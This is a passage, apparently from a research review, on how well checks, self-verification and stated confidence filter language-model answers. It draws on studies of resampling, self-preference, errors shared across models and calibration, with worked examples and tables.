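If the check rejects an answer, the model can try again until one passes. Each attempt at a given question has the same probabilities: pt of producing a correct answer that passes, and (1 − p)f of producing a wrong answer that passes. The first answer to pass is therefore correct with probability pt / (pt + (1 − p)f), regardless of how many attempts came before it. More attempts make it more likely that an answer will pass, but they cannot raise accuracy above this value.

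Iyengar writes the chance of getting a correct answer within N attempts as that value multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that any one attempt passes. The average number of attempts needed is 1/s, which is only 1.1 for Gemma on trivia because the check accepts 91 percent of all answers. If every question had a base rate of 10 percent and Gemma's t and f stayed the same, one attempt would yield a correct accepted answer 9.8 percent of the time and ten attempts 13.8 percent. Coverage, the chance that at least one of the ten answers is correct, would be 65 percent.

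*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. Llama-3-8B-Instruct generated up to 10,000 answers to each of 128 competition mathematics problems. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage (the share of problems with at least one correct answer) rose from 82.9 to 98.44 percent. The selection methods tested included majority voting and reward models, which are trained to score answers, but accuracy with the best method rose only from 40.50 to 41.41 percent. More sampling helped much more when software tests could identify the successful attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of faults in real software projects, another model solved 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250.

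Software tests are also imperfect checks, because faulty code can pass them. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) filtered solutions to two sets of short programming tasks using the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to judge which solutions were correct. Among solutions that passed the original tests, those by weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, even the accepted solutions were correct less often than a single unfiltered attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have let those models match its accuracy.

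They also looked for the best number of attempts when an accepted wrong answer does harm. An accepted solution earned 1 point if it was correct and lost a set number of points if it was wrong, and a task with no accepted solution scored 0. The best number of attempts was often below 10, even though the score didn't count computing time. With a penalty of 4 points, it was 5 or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

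This is surprising at first, since each new attempt at a question has the same chance of success as the last. The explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Easy ones usually pass within an attempt or two, so the tasks that still need another attempt are mostly hard, and on those an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and his co-authors modelled this with values based on Llama 3.1 8B. In their model, 58 percent of tasks are easy and the model solves them 87 percent of the time. The rest are hard and it solves them 13 percent of the time. The tests accept every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones. Working through the first three attempts gives:

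| Attempt | Hard tasks among those still open | Chance of accepting a correct answer | Chance of accepting a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, the filter is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a correct one. If accepting a wrong answer does as much harm as accepting a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. If the harm is ten times as great, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average. Stroebl and colleagues found that with harm this large, the best number of attempts was zero for almost all the models they examined.

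The same values also show why the filtering formula applies to each question separately. After one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the filter accepts about 56 correct solutions and 11 wrong ones, so 84 percent of accepted solutions are correct. If the model keeps trying until every task has an accepted solution, about 72 are correct and 28 are wrong, so there are more correct solutions but accuracy among the accepted ones falls to 72 percent. With p and f averaged over the whole set, the formula would have predicted that accuracy would stay at 84 percent.

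Dorner and colleagues later studied resampling more generally. They compared drawing answers until one scores above a threshold with best-of-N, which draws a fixed number of answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The accuracy of both methods approaches the same limit as the number of samples grows. For the same average number of samples, drawing until one passes is at least as accurate as best-of-N if the ROC curve has the usual shape, in which t/f never falls as the threshold rises.

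They also proved that results with a few samples do not predict results with many. With few samples, the threshold for accepting an answer has to be lenient, so performance depends on how well the checker recognises the worst answers. More samples allow a stricter threshold, and performance then depends on how well the checker distinguishes among the highest-scoring answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter checker and a 32-billion-parameter checker from the same family performed equally well with few samples, but a clear gap opened as the number grew. A developer who compared them using few samples could therefore have chosen the one that performs worse with many.

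Lu and colleagues tested whether a single round of checking could predict the benefit of resampling. They paired 12 models as solvers with the same 12 as checkers and allowed up to ten attempts per question. Verifier gain predicted the actual improvement, and was more accurate at ten attempts than at three, as expected, because it describes the long-run limit.

### Choosing the filter for the model and the budget

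Iyengar's study suggests that no fixed rule for sampling and checking works in every setting. With one attempt per software repair, the best policy was to submit it unchecked. With two attempts, a lenient threshold for accepting a repair was best, and with four or more, a stricter one was. When more attempts are available, a false rejection only means trying again, while a false acceptance still ends the search with a wrong answer.

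Iyengar's method estimates the relevant rates from a small set of questions with known answers, then uses them to choose the number of samples, the models and the amount of checking. On new questions, the best version of the method for each setting came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight. Each fixed rule, such as always using the strongest model, fell at least 2.5 points short in at least one setting.

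Developers also need to measure f again when they change the model that writes the answers. Across 17 models tested on one of the programming sets, Iyengar found that wrong solutions from stronger models passed the original tests more often, with the share rising from 1.5 percent for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication of the 2024 work by Stroebl and his co-authors, but that study measured the share of accepted solutions that were wrong, which was higher for weaker models.

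Both can be true because stronger models make fewer errors, but the errors they make are harder to detect. Suppose a weak model solves 10 percent of tasks and 1.5 percent of its wrong solutions pass the tests, while a strong model solves 90 percent and 31 percent of its wrong solutions pass. If the tests accept all correct solutions, 88 percent of the weak model's accepted solutions are correct, compared with 97 percent of the strong model's. Filtering multiplies the odds that a solution is correct by 67 for the weak model and by only about 3 for the strong one.

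When a filter scores answers, the choice of threshold may partly explain why a larger model's wrong answers pass more often. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 reward models passed a larger share of wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model than from an 8-billion-parameter one. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each Llama model so that 90 percent of its correct answers passed, only 9 of the 19 reward models still did so, about what chance would produce.

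Checking an answer more times helps only if it raises t/f, the acceptance rate for correct answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. On MATH-500, a judge chosen at random from eight accepted 93.1 percent of correct answers and 50.7 percent of wrong ones. A majority vote over nine such calls accepted 95.5 percent of correct answers and 53.4 percent of wrong ones, so t/f fell slightly, from 1.84 to 1.79, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, and a majority vote cannot remove an error that most judges share. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and slightly raised the acceptance of correct ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, the share of questions solved rose by 4.8 points.

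## Verdicts on a model's own answers and on other models' answers

Models also tend to accept a larger share of their own wrong answers than of other models' wrong answers. There are three main explanations. First, the layout of the conversation presents the answer as the model's own, which makes the model less likely to question it. Second, the model favours text that resembles its own, even when nothing identifies the author. Third, the model accepts a wrong answer because it would have given the same one. Hiding the author removes the effect of the layout, but the model can still accept mistakes it would have made itself, so the right remedy depends on the cause.

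### Selecting from a model's own samples

Jain, in *The Self-Verification Cliff* (2026), tested how well models choose among their own answers to 86 problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so grading is unambiguous. GPT-5.4-mini attempted each problem eight times and reached a correct answer at least once on 47 problems (54.7 percent). When it had to choose one of its eight answers, it chose correctly on only 36 problems (41.9 percent). On the remaining 11 of those 47 problems, it picked a wrong answer even though it had also produced a correct one.

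Jain reports that GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36 percent of the possible gain from sampling, and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43 percent. If the gain is measured from single-attempt accuracy, as seems likely, GPT-5.4-mini was right about 35 percent of the time on one attempt, and choosing among eight attempts added 7 percentage points out of a possible 20. Majority voting did not solve the problem either. A vote fails when the correct answer appears in only one or two of the eight samples and some wrong answer appears more often.

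When a stronger model from another family selected the answers, the share of correct selections was 3.5 points higher than with self-selection. With a weaker one, it was 2.3 points lower. Jain concludes that an outside checker helps only if it is at least as capable as the model that wrote the answers. This is plausible, but with 86 problems the gain is three problems and the loss is two, and both could easily be chance.

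Jain also found that the stronger of the two answering models had the larger gap between coverage and selection. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but other work is consistent with one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, found that training a model to solve problems better did not make it correspondingly better at checking its own solutions. Lu and colleagues found that additional training in reasoning made two generations of Qwen models more accurate, but they also accepted more of their own wrong answers.

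Lu and colleagues suggest that reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check while solving. They searched models' solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96 percent of Qwen3's outputs and 73 percent of DeepSeek's, but in only 1 to 2 percent of those from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. If this explanation is right, most errors in a reasoning model's final answers are ones the model has already failed to notice. But the phrases are only a rough sign of checking, because a model can write "let me check" without testing anything.

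In an early study from 2024, Stechly and colleagues found that self-critique hurt GPT-4's performance, largely because the model rejected valid solutions. More recent studies mostly report that models accept too many wrong answers. Another early study, *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, compared how well several models generated answers with how well they chose among answers they had already generated. The models were not reliably better at choosing, which casts doubt on the assumption that choosing is easier.

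How much self-checking helps also depends on the task. Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested five open models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on two sets of multiple-choice questions: ARC-Challenge, which contains difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Phalod treated the option with the highest probability per token as the model's answer, then asked the same model whether that answer was correct. Phalod used the probability of "True" as the score and compared it with the probability the model had already given the answer, which requires no extra call.

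| Model and question set | AUROC of the answer's probability | AUROC of the self-check |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.555 | 0.886 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.593 | 0.667 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.614 | 0.494 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.562 | 0.363 |

For Qwen 2.5 7B, the check was very useful on science questions and only slightly useful on misconceptions. TinyLlama's score of 0.363 is worse than chance because the model usually gave a higher probability of "True" to its wrong answers than to its correct ones. A model that learned a popular myth in training may well give the myth as its answer and then confirm it when asked. Phalod chose the two question sets for this contrast but does not treat the contrast as proof of the cause.

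The large gain on ARC-Challenge is also partly due to a weak baseline, since 0.555 is barely better than guessing. Summing the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens, without correcting for length, gave a stronger baseline that often beat the self-check on TruthfulQA. The prompt's wording also mattered. With the smaller Qwen model on TruthfulQA, the self-check scored 0.548 with the default question and 0.620 when the prompt described the task as an audit. The baseline scored 0.611, so the choice of prompt determined whether checking seemed to help.

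### Answers presented as the model's own

Single-model tests cannot show why a model accepts its own errors. For that, researchers have to change one feature of the answer and keep the rest the same. The three explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Same text, moved from the model's reply to the user's message | Author hidden, same answer reworded by another model |
|---|---|---|
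| Visible authorship | Model accepts fewer errors | No change |
| Familiar style | No change | Model accepts fewer errors |
| Shared mistakes | No change | No change |

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) ran the test in the middle column. One version inserts a wrong answer at the start of the model's own reply and lets the model continue. The other puts the same wrong answer in the user's message, and the model starts a new reply. In Tsui's simplest example, the model is asked for 1 + 1 and the inserted answer is 3. The model ended its reply without comment when the 3 was in its own text, but corrected it when it came from the user.

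Tsui used 286 trivial tasks with simple errors, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with planted reasoning errors, and 448 solutions in which language models had made genuine errors. The "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's text / accuracy with the error in the user's text).

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its accuracy when an error is in its own answer rather than the user's message. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80 percent of the time when the error is the user's and 28 percent of the time when the error is its own has a blind spot of 65 percent. The average for 14 open models without extended reasoning was 64.5 percent. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few commercial models that allowed errors to be inserted into their own answers, scored 41.4 percent.

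Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3 percent on average. DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on errors in its own text rose from 57 to 90 percent, close to the 91 percent of DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart. The models could therefore correct many of these errors but did not do so without the added word. But every item in the benchmark contains an error, so it cannot measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

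The two versions differ in what the model would naturally do next, as well as in apparent authorship. When the error is in the user's message, the model is about to start a new reply, where a correction is natural, but when the error is in the model's own finished answer, the natural next step is to stop. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these effects and attributes the blind spot to "conversational role" rather than authorship. The success of "Wait" suggests that stopping too early is a large part of the problem, because the word prompts the model to continue without changing the author.

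Training data probably explains much of this. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "Wait" and "However", in datasets used to train models. The median example contained none in ordinary instruction datasets, but 30 and 170 in two large sets of reasoning traces. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 reasoning traces cut its blind spot by 76 percent on average. Almost none of those traces were about mathematics, yet the model got better at correcting mathematical errors, so it seems to have learned a general habit of correcting itself. Existing reasoning models had little or no blind spot.

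Tsui also looked for a cause inside two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. As a model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. Tsui measured the average difference in activations between the two versions of the test, then subtracted it while the model was processing an error in its own text. The model then corrected more of these errors, whereas subtracting a random change of the same size generally had little effect. The word "Wait" barely shifted the activations along this difference, so it must work mainly in some other way.

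The blind spot explains much less about the errors that models make naturally. When Tsui presented models' own uncorrected errors to them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 percent. Visible authorship therefore accounts for at least a small share of these failures, but not for most of them.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used a similar design to study confidence instead of correction. They gave six open models multiple-choice questions with one of the four options filled in as the answer, either in the model's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked each model to rate how likely that answer was to be correct. They repeated this for all four options, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were ones it would probably not have chosen. This largely rules out shared mistakes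 as an explanation for the difference in confidence between the two placements. Style cannot explain the difference either, because the answer was the same in both places.

Confidence was higher when the answer appeared in the model's reply, by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points depending on how the researchers asked for it. For GPT-5.2 the difference was 8 to 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. One version of the prompt also used "your answer" where the other used "the answer", which may have added to the effect. On school mathematics, the largest Gemma model tested showed a difference of only 2 to 3 points.

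The extra confidence applied to correct and wrong answers alike. This matters most for a filter with a fixed threshold, which will pass more wrong answers. A developer who can adjust the threshold could offset some of the increase. The study measured calibration but not AUROC, so it is unclear how much moving the answer into the user's message helps the model tell right answers from wrong ones.

These results fit the code-review experiment by Khullar and colleagues. Models rated a patch more leniently in the conversation where they had written it, but telling them they were the author made little difference. The answer's position in the conversation seems to matter more than an explicit label, so checking the answer in a fresh context is a sensible precaution that takes little effort.

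### Wrong answers with the author hidden

In Jin and colleagues' experiments on medical images, hiding who wrote each answer did not remove the models' leniency toward their own. Six models made 122,364 judgements of 20,394 wrong answers without being shown who had written them. After a regression accounted for differences between the judges and between the models that wrote the answers, all six were still more likely to accept their own errors than those of other models.

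The reported odds ratio for this effect ranged from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma. Suppose a judge accepts 60 percent of another model's wrong answers, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises the odds to about 3.5 to 1, so the judge would accept 78 percent of its own comparable errors. With an odds ratio of 8.53, it would accept 93 percent.

Jin and colleagues then tested whether the models favour all their own answers or only the wrong ones. They had every model judge the same 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, the models accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. The difference of 7.1 points has a 95 percent interval from 2.2 to 12.0, so general favouritism does not seem to fully explain why the models accept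 their own wrong answers more often.

The evidence for this last step is weaker than the evidence that models accept more of their own errors. Only three of the six models showed a clear difference between wrong and correct answers, and one of them, Gemma 4, had a difference of 26 points. Without Gemma 4, the average difference falls to about 3 points.

A judge's preference for its own correct answers need not come from favouritism either. Some of the other models' correct answers are to questions the judge would get wrong, and it is likely to reject those because they conflict with its own answers. This can't happen with its own correct answers, so it will accept more of them even if it judges every answer only by whether it agrees.

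Another of their experiments supports the explanation based on shared mistakes. The models answered 1,503 questions again without seeing their earlier wrong answers. They repeated the same error or gave a compatible one in 76 percent of cases and reached the correct answer in only 8 percent. A model that would give the same wrong answer again is unlikely to reject it as a judge, whether the answer is its own or another model's. These were small models working on images, and larger models may repeat fewer of their errors on text.

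The effect of familiar style is harder to isolate. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* reviews earlier work and concludes that self-preference is clearest when models rate or compare the quality of free-form text. In one of the studies it reviews, models that were better at recognising their own text also favoured it more. Style should matter less in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, than in tasks that leave room for taste, although a familiar line of argument may still seem more convincing.

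Lu and colleagues studied 132 pairs of different models, with one model as the solver and the other as the checker. To measure how similar the two models' solutions were, they converted each solution into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The more similar the solutions were, the more of the solver's wrong answers the checker accepted. This held both within and across model families. But solutions that contain the same mistake also look similar on this measure, so checkers may have accepted wrong answers because the style was familiar or because they tend to make the same mistakes. Having a third model reword the solutions without changing their content would help separate these explanations.

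Lu and colleagues also grouped their results by how solver and checker were related. The gains from filtering were smallest when models checked their own answers, slightly larger when they checked other models in their family, and largest when they checked models from other families. Models that solved more problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and from their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

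Part of the advantage of checking across families probably comes from the choice of solvers. A strong model that checks its own answers has few errors to remove, and those errors tend to be subtle. When it checks other families, many of the solvers are weaker and make more errors, which are easier to see. Jin and colleagues corrected for differences between solvers, but the averages by family don't include this correction. Using a checker from another family is still reasonable, though the gain may be smaller when the two models are equally strong.

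In *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both caught errors least often in Gemini's solutions. Gemini may therefore have missed more of its own errors because they were harder to find, rather than because of self-preference.

### Errors that different models share

Checkers from other model families are useful only if they make different mistakes from the model they check. Several studies have found that different models often give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 349 models on one collection of benchmark results and 71 on another. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the larger collection and 60 percent in the smaller one, about double the baselines or higher.

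Accurate models shared more of their errors, especially with other accurate models. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models were more alike, using a measure that adjusts for accuracy. The adjustment is necessary because two models that are each right 90 percent of the time must both be right, and therefore agree, on at least 80 percent of questions, whatever mistakes they make. Harder questions increased the similarity only slightly, so the trend does not seem to arise just because strong models fail only on hard questions.

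Such figures are easy to misread because they depend on which cases the researchers count. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has each model answer every question five times. For each pair of models, it compares every run of one with every run of the other. It counts only the pairings in which at least one model is wrong, and its score is the share of these in which both give the same wrong answer.

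The correct answer to the question about average speed is 40. Suppose one model answers 45 in three of its five runs, the other model answers 45 in two of its five, and all the remaining runs are correct. Of the 25 pairings, six contain two 45s and six contain two correct answers. The score excludes the pairings in which both models are correct, so it is 6 out of 19, or 32 percent. If the researchers counted only pairings in which both models are wrong, agreement would be 100 percent. The 32 percent figure is lower because it also counts pairings in which only one model is wrong.

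Shared errors limit what models can achieve by voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 percent. The best single model scored 90.5 percent. Weaker models probably account for some of the shortfall. But when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average, so shared errors probably explain much of the rest.

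Different models also make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between models, while the typical range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Surprising events push every forecaster's errors in the same direction, so some correlation would appear even between models with nothing in common. The three models are also old by current standards.

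All these studies compare models' answers, not their verdicts on other models' answers. A model can make a mistake when answering and still recognise it when checking, particularly if checking is the easier task. Iyengar's data are more direct evidence, since at least six of eight judges accepted a third of the wrong answers on MATH-500. Using a different model as the checker therefore probably removes some errors that self-checking misses but leaves many others.

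### Answers from an earlier version of the model

Developers often use a new model to check its predecessor's work, such as by reviewing old reports or filtering old outputs for training. Direct tests of this seem scarce. Lu and colleagues studied two such generations, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen3, but they treated them as separate families, so their averages combine Qwen3's verdicts on Qwen 2.5 with its verdicts on unrelated models. They also counted a model before and after its final training as two families. Their results within a family are for models of different sizes from the same generation.

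Results from unrelated models do not carry over directly to a predecessor. The important unknown is how many of the predecessor's wrong answers the newer model would also give. Call this share s. Suppose the newer model accepts a share a of the errors it would repeat and a share b of all the others. Its false acceptance rate on the predecessor's answers is then

sa + (1 − s)b.

Testing a model on its own errors gives a rough estimate of a. Testing it on unrelated models' errors gives some idea of b, but may underestimate b if those errors are easier to recognise. Neither test measures s.

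*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* includes one pair of closely related models, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.2 90B Vision, which gave the same wrong answer 97 percent of the time when both were wrong. Llama 3.2 90B Vision is based on an earlier text-only model. A successor trained from scratch has more opportunity to differ, so 97 percent is probably close to the upper limit. The figure also covers only questions that both models got wrong. A better successor will correctly answer some questions that its predecessor got wrong, which lowers s.

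Suppose a newer model accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers it would also give and 40 percent of other wrong answers. If it correctly answers half of the questions its predecessor got wrong and repeats the predecessor's error on 97 percent of the rest, then s, the share of the predecessor's errors it repeats, is about 0.49, and it accepts 59 percent of the predecessor's wrong answers. If it correctly answers nine in ten of those questions, with the same repeat rate on the rest, s is about 0.10 and it accepts 44 percent. A newer model is therefore most useful as a checker on the kinds of question where it has improved most. An overall benchmark score does not show this, because the improvement may be on different questions from the ones being checked.

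In a simple, direct test, researchers would collect the predecessor's wrong answers, have the newer model answer the same questions in a fresh context, and then have it judge the old answers without being told which model wrote them. Reporting separately how often it accepts errors it repeats and errors it doesn't would show how much of its leniency comes from shared mistakes. Adding an unrelated model of similar ability as a second judge, and adding that model's answers to the set being judged, would show whether the newer model is especially likely to accept its predecessor's errors or whether those errors are just hard for any model to detect.

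## Using stated confidence as the filter

To filter answers by stated confidence, a user asks the model for an answer and the chance, from 0 to 100, that the answer is right. Ordinary software then keeps the answers at or above a threshold and drops the rest. Stating the number takes only a few extra tokens. The number is also available when a developer does not release token probabilities, which is why Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it to study commercial reasoning models in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*.

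To find out what a threshold does, a developer runs the model on questions with known answers and counts how many correct and wrong answers remain at each possible threshold. If the stated numbers were accurate probabilities, the developer could skip this step and work out the threshold from the harm that a wrong answer does. Suppose a correct answer does one unit of good and a wrong one does k units of harm. An answer with probability p of being right is worth keeping if p is greater than k(1 − p), which is the same as

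p > k / (k + 1).

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the confidence threshold should be 80 percent; if it does nine times as much, 90 percent. This only works if answers the model rates at 90 percent are right 90 percent of the time.

### Ranking answers and being calibrated

Good calibration does not guarantee that a model gives its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, and a badly overconfident model can still do this well. Suppose two models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right.

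| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the higher score | 60 answers at "99", 57 correct | 50 answers at "75", 35 correct |
| Answers with the lower score | 40 answers at "90", 13 correct | 50 answers at "65", 35 correct |
| Average stated confidence | 95% | 70% |
| Accuracy of all answers | 70% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the filter keeps only the higher score | 95% | 70% |

Model A overstates its chance of being correct by 25 points, but a threshold of 95 removes 27 of its 30 wrong answers. Model B's average confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but the answers it rates at 75 are correct no more often than those it rates at 65, so a filter discards half of its correct answers without making the remaining ones more accurate. Model A's numbers would still mislead a developer who took them at face value, because a threshold of 90 would keep every answer.

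The same mismatch occurs in real models. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked GPT-5.4 for its confidence after it had answered trivia and mathematics questions. The model's calibration error was lower on trivia (0.19) than on mathematics (0.32), but its confidence separated correct from wrong answers better on mathematics (AUROC 0.75) than on trivia (0.61). Someone choosing where to use a confidence filter by calibration error alone would therefore pick trivia, where the filter works less well.

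### Six models with buried evidence

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested one leading model from each of six companies on questions about an invented collection of financial documents. One kind of question asks whether a fund may buy more of something it already holds. To answer, the model has to find the rules in force on the day of a meeting, the clause that limits how concentrated the fund may be, and the fund's current value in a monthly report. The models searched the files with command-line tools, then returned an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files that supported the answer. Each model attempted all 41 questions three times.

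Sánchez ran the test in two conditions. In the "clean" condition, the folder held only the documents needed for the answer. In the "buried" condition, it held the whole collection, so the models had to find the relevant documents among many irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 4 to 18 percentage points lower in the buried condition, depending on the model.

In the buried condition, 167 wrong answers came with a confidence score. The models rated 120 of these (72 percent) at 80 or above and 15 (9 percent) below 50. No model declined to answer, but the instructions required an answer and the scoring gave no credit for declining, so the test cannot show whether the models would have declined if allowed to.

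The 72 percent figure also depends on the grading. The grader looked for the expected text or a listed alternative, and could mark "$8.4M" wrong when the key said "$8.4 million". High confidence in such an answer is justified, so these grading mistakes inflate the number of confident errors. When Sánchez rescored the answers with a provisional automated method that accepted more equivalent wordings, fewer answers counted as wrong, and the share of those rated at 80 or above fell to about 50 percent. That is still a large share, but the exact figure is uncertain.

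The models also gave high scores to nearly all their correct answers. Based on the totals of Sánchez's original counts, a threshold of 80 would have kept 97 percent of the correct answers and 72 percent of the wrong ones. Accuracy would have risen from 77 percent among all scored answers to 82 percent among those kept. Gemma 3 27B's yes-or-no verdicts on its own trivia answers had similar rates, passing 98 percent of the correct answers and 68 percent of the wrong ones.

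A threshold of 90 shows how much the models differ. The table counts an answer without a score as discarded.

| Model | Accuracy before filtering | Accuracy of kept answers | Correct answers lost | Wrong answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | 74% | 93% | 20 of 91 | 5 of 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | 80% | 92% | 21 of 99 | 7 of 24 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 78% | 89% | 23 of 95 | 9 of 27 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 79% | 81% | 1 of 97 | 22 of 26 |
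| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67% | 80% | 1 of 83 | 21 of 40 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 74% | 78% | 12 of 91 | 22 of 32 |

For Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.3 and Fable 5, stated confidence was a useful filter even in this difficult setting. Qwen3.8-Max was overconfident by 11 points on average, so it resembles Model A. GPT-5.6-sol rated 118 of its 123 answers at 90 or above, so a threshold of 90 would remove very few of them. A threshold of 98 or 99 might have separated its answers better, but Sánchez groups all scores from 90 to 100 in one band. Gemini 3.1 Pro's gain comes partly from nine answers it gave without a score. All nine were wrong, as were the five unscored answers from Fable 5 and GLM-5.3, so a missing score predicted a wrong answer better than most low scores did.

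The samples are small. Qwen3.8-Max rated 76 answers at 90 or above, and 93 percent of them were correct. If those answers were independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for that accuracy would be about 86 to 97 percent. The real uncertainty is greater because the three attempts at each question tend to succeed or fail together.

Now suppose that a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, so the formula gives a threshold of 90 percent. Qwen3.8-Max's kept answers would produce 71 units of good and 45 of harm, a net gain of 26. At the same threshold, GPT-5.6-sol's would produce 96 units of good and 198 of harm, a net loss of 102, which is worse than giving no answers at all.

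For GPT-5.6-sol, whether the search budget ran out was a better guide to whether an answer was right than the model's stated confidence. The budget ran out in a fifth of the cases, and the model had to answer with what it had found. It was right in 44 percent of those cases and 88 percent of the others. Discarding the forced answers would have removed 14 of its 26 errors and 11 of its 97 correct answers, while the confidence threshold of 90 removed only four errors. Software can record whether the budget ran out without asking the model. The same rule would have worked poorly for Fable 5, which gave more than half of its answers after its budget ran out and got 72 percent of those right.

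### More reasoning and a second look

Mei and colleagues measured the calibration of four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models often stated confidence above 85 percent in wrong answers. They looked well calibrated on older multiple-choice exams they had nearly mastered, but poorly calibrated on GPQA's graduate-level science questions and on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

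Much of this difference arises because calibration error depends on accuracy as well as stated confidence. A model that always states 90 percent confidence has a calibration error of 5 points when it is right 95 percent of the time, and of 50 points when it is right 40 percent of the time, even though its behaviour is the same. For the Gemini model in the study, accuracy and calibration error had an almost perfect negative correlation across the question sets, as expected if its confidence barely changed with difficulty. The correlation was weaker for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (−0.69), which stayed better calibrated than the others on hard questions.

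Longer reasoning can make a model's stated confidence more or less accurate, depending on the question. Mei and colleagues gave o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet low, medium and high reasoning budgets. On GPQA, moving from low to high raised average accuracy by 10.8 percent and lowered calibration error by 5.5 percent. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only a little and calibration error rose by much more, because the models became surer of their wrong answers. A plausible reason is that more reasoning can help solve a science problem but can't derive a date the model never learned. In that case, it mostly adds arguments for the model's first guess.

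Another method was to give a model in a fresh session the question, the earlier reasoning and the answer, and have it estimate the chance that the answer was right, without letting it change the answer. One question was when the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a "splash piece" from the sculptor Richard Serra. The first session gave 1961 with 75 percent confidence, but the correct year was 1969. In the second session, the model was asked to look for flaws. It noted that the argument relied on rough guesses about the artists' lives and lowered the estimate to 20 percent.

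A neutral request to think about uncertainty made average calibration slightly worse, while a request to find flaws improved it, particularly on SimpleQA. Taking a second look improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, so it is not a safe default.

Even where calibration improved, the filter may not have improved. Mei and colleagues measured calibration but not discrimination, and prompting a model to look for flaws may simply lower all its confidence scores. When most answers are wrong, lower scores bring confidence closer to accuracy without separating correct answers from wrong ones. The strict verdict prompt in the earlier worked example had the same weakness, since it halved false acceptance but hardly changed d′.

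In Kale's experiments, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 estimated their chance of solving a problem before attempting it. After answering, they estimated the chance that their written answer was correct.

| Model and task | Calibration error, before and after answering | AUROC, before and after answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 0.195, 0.194 | 0.567, 0.606 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.381, 0.315 | 0.719, 0.751 |
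| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 0.483, 0.286 | 0.679, 0.690 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 0.071, 0.077 | 0.656, 0.703 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.188, 0.108 | 0.500, 0.791 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 0.341, 0.472 | 0.767, 0.695 |

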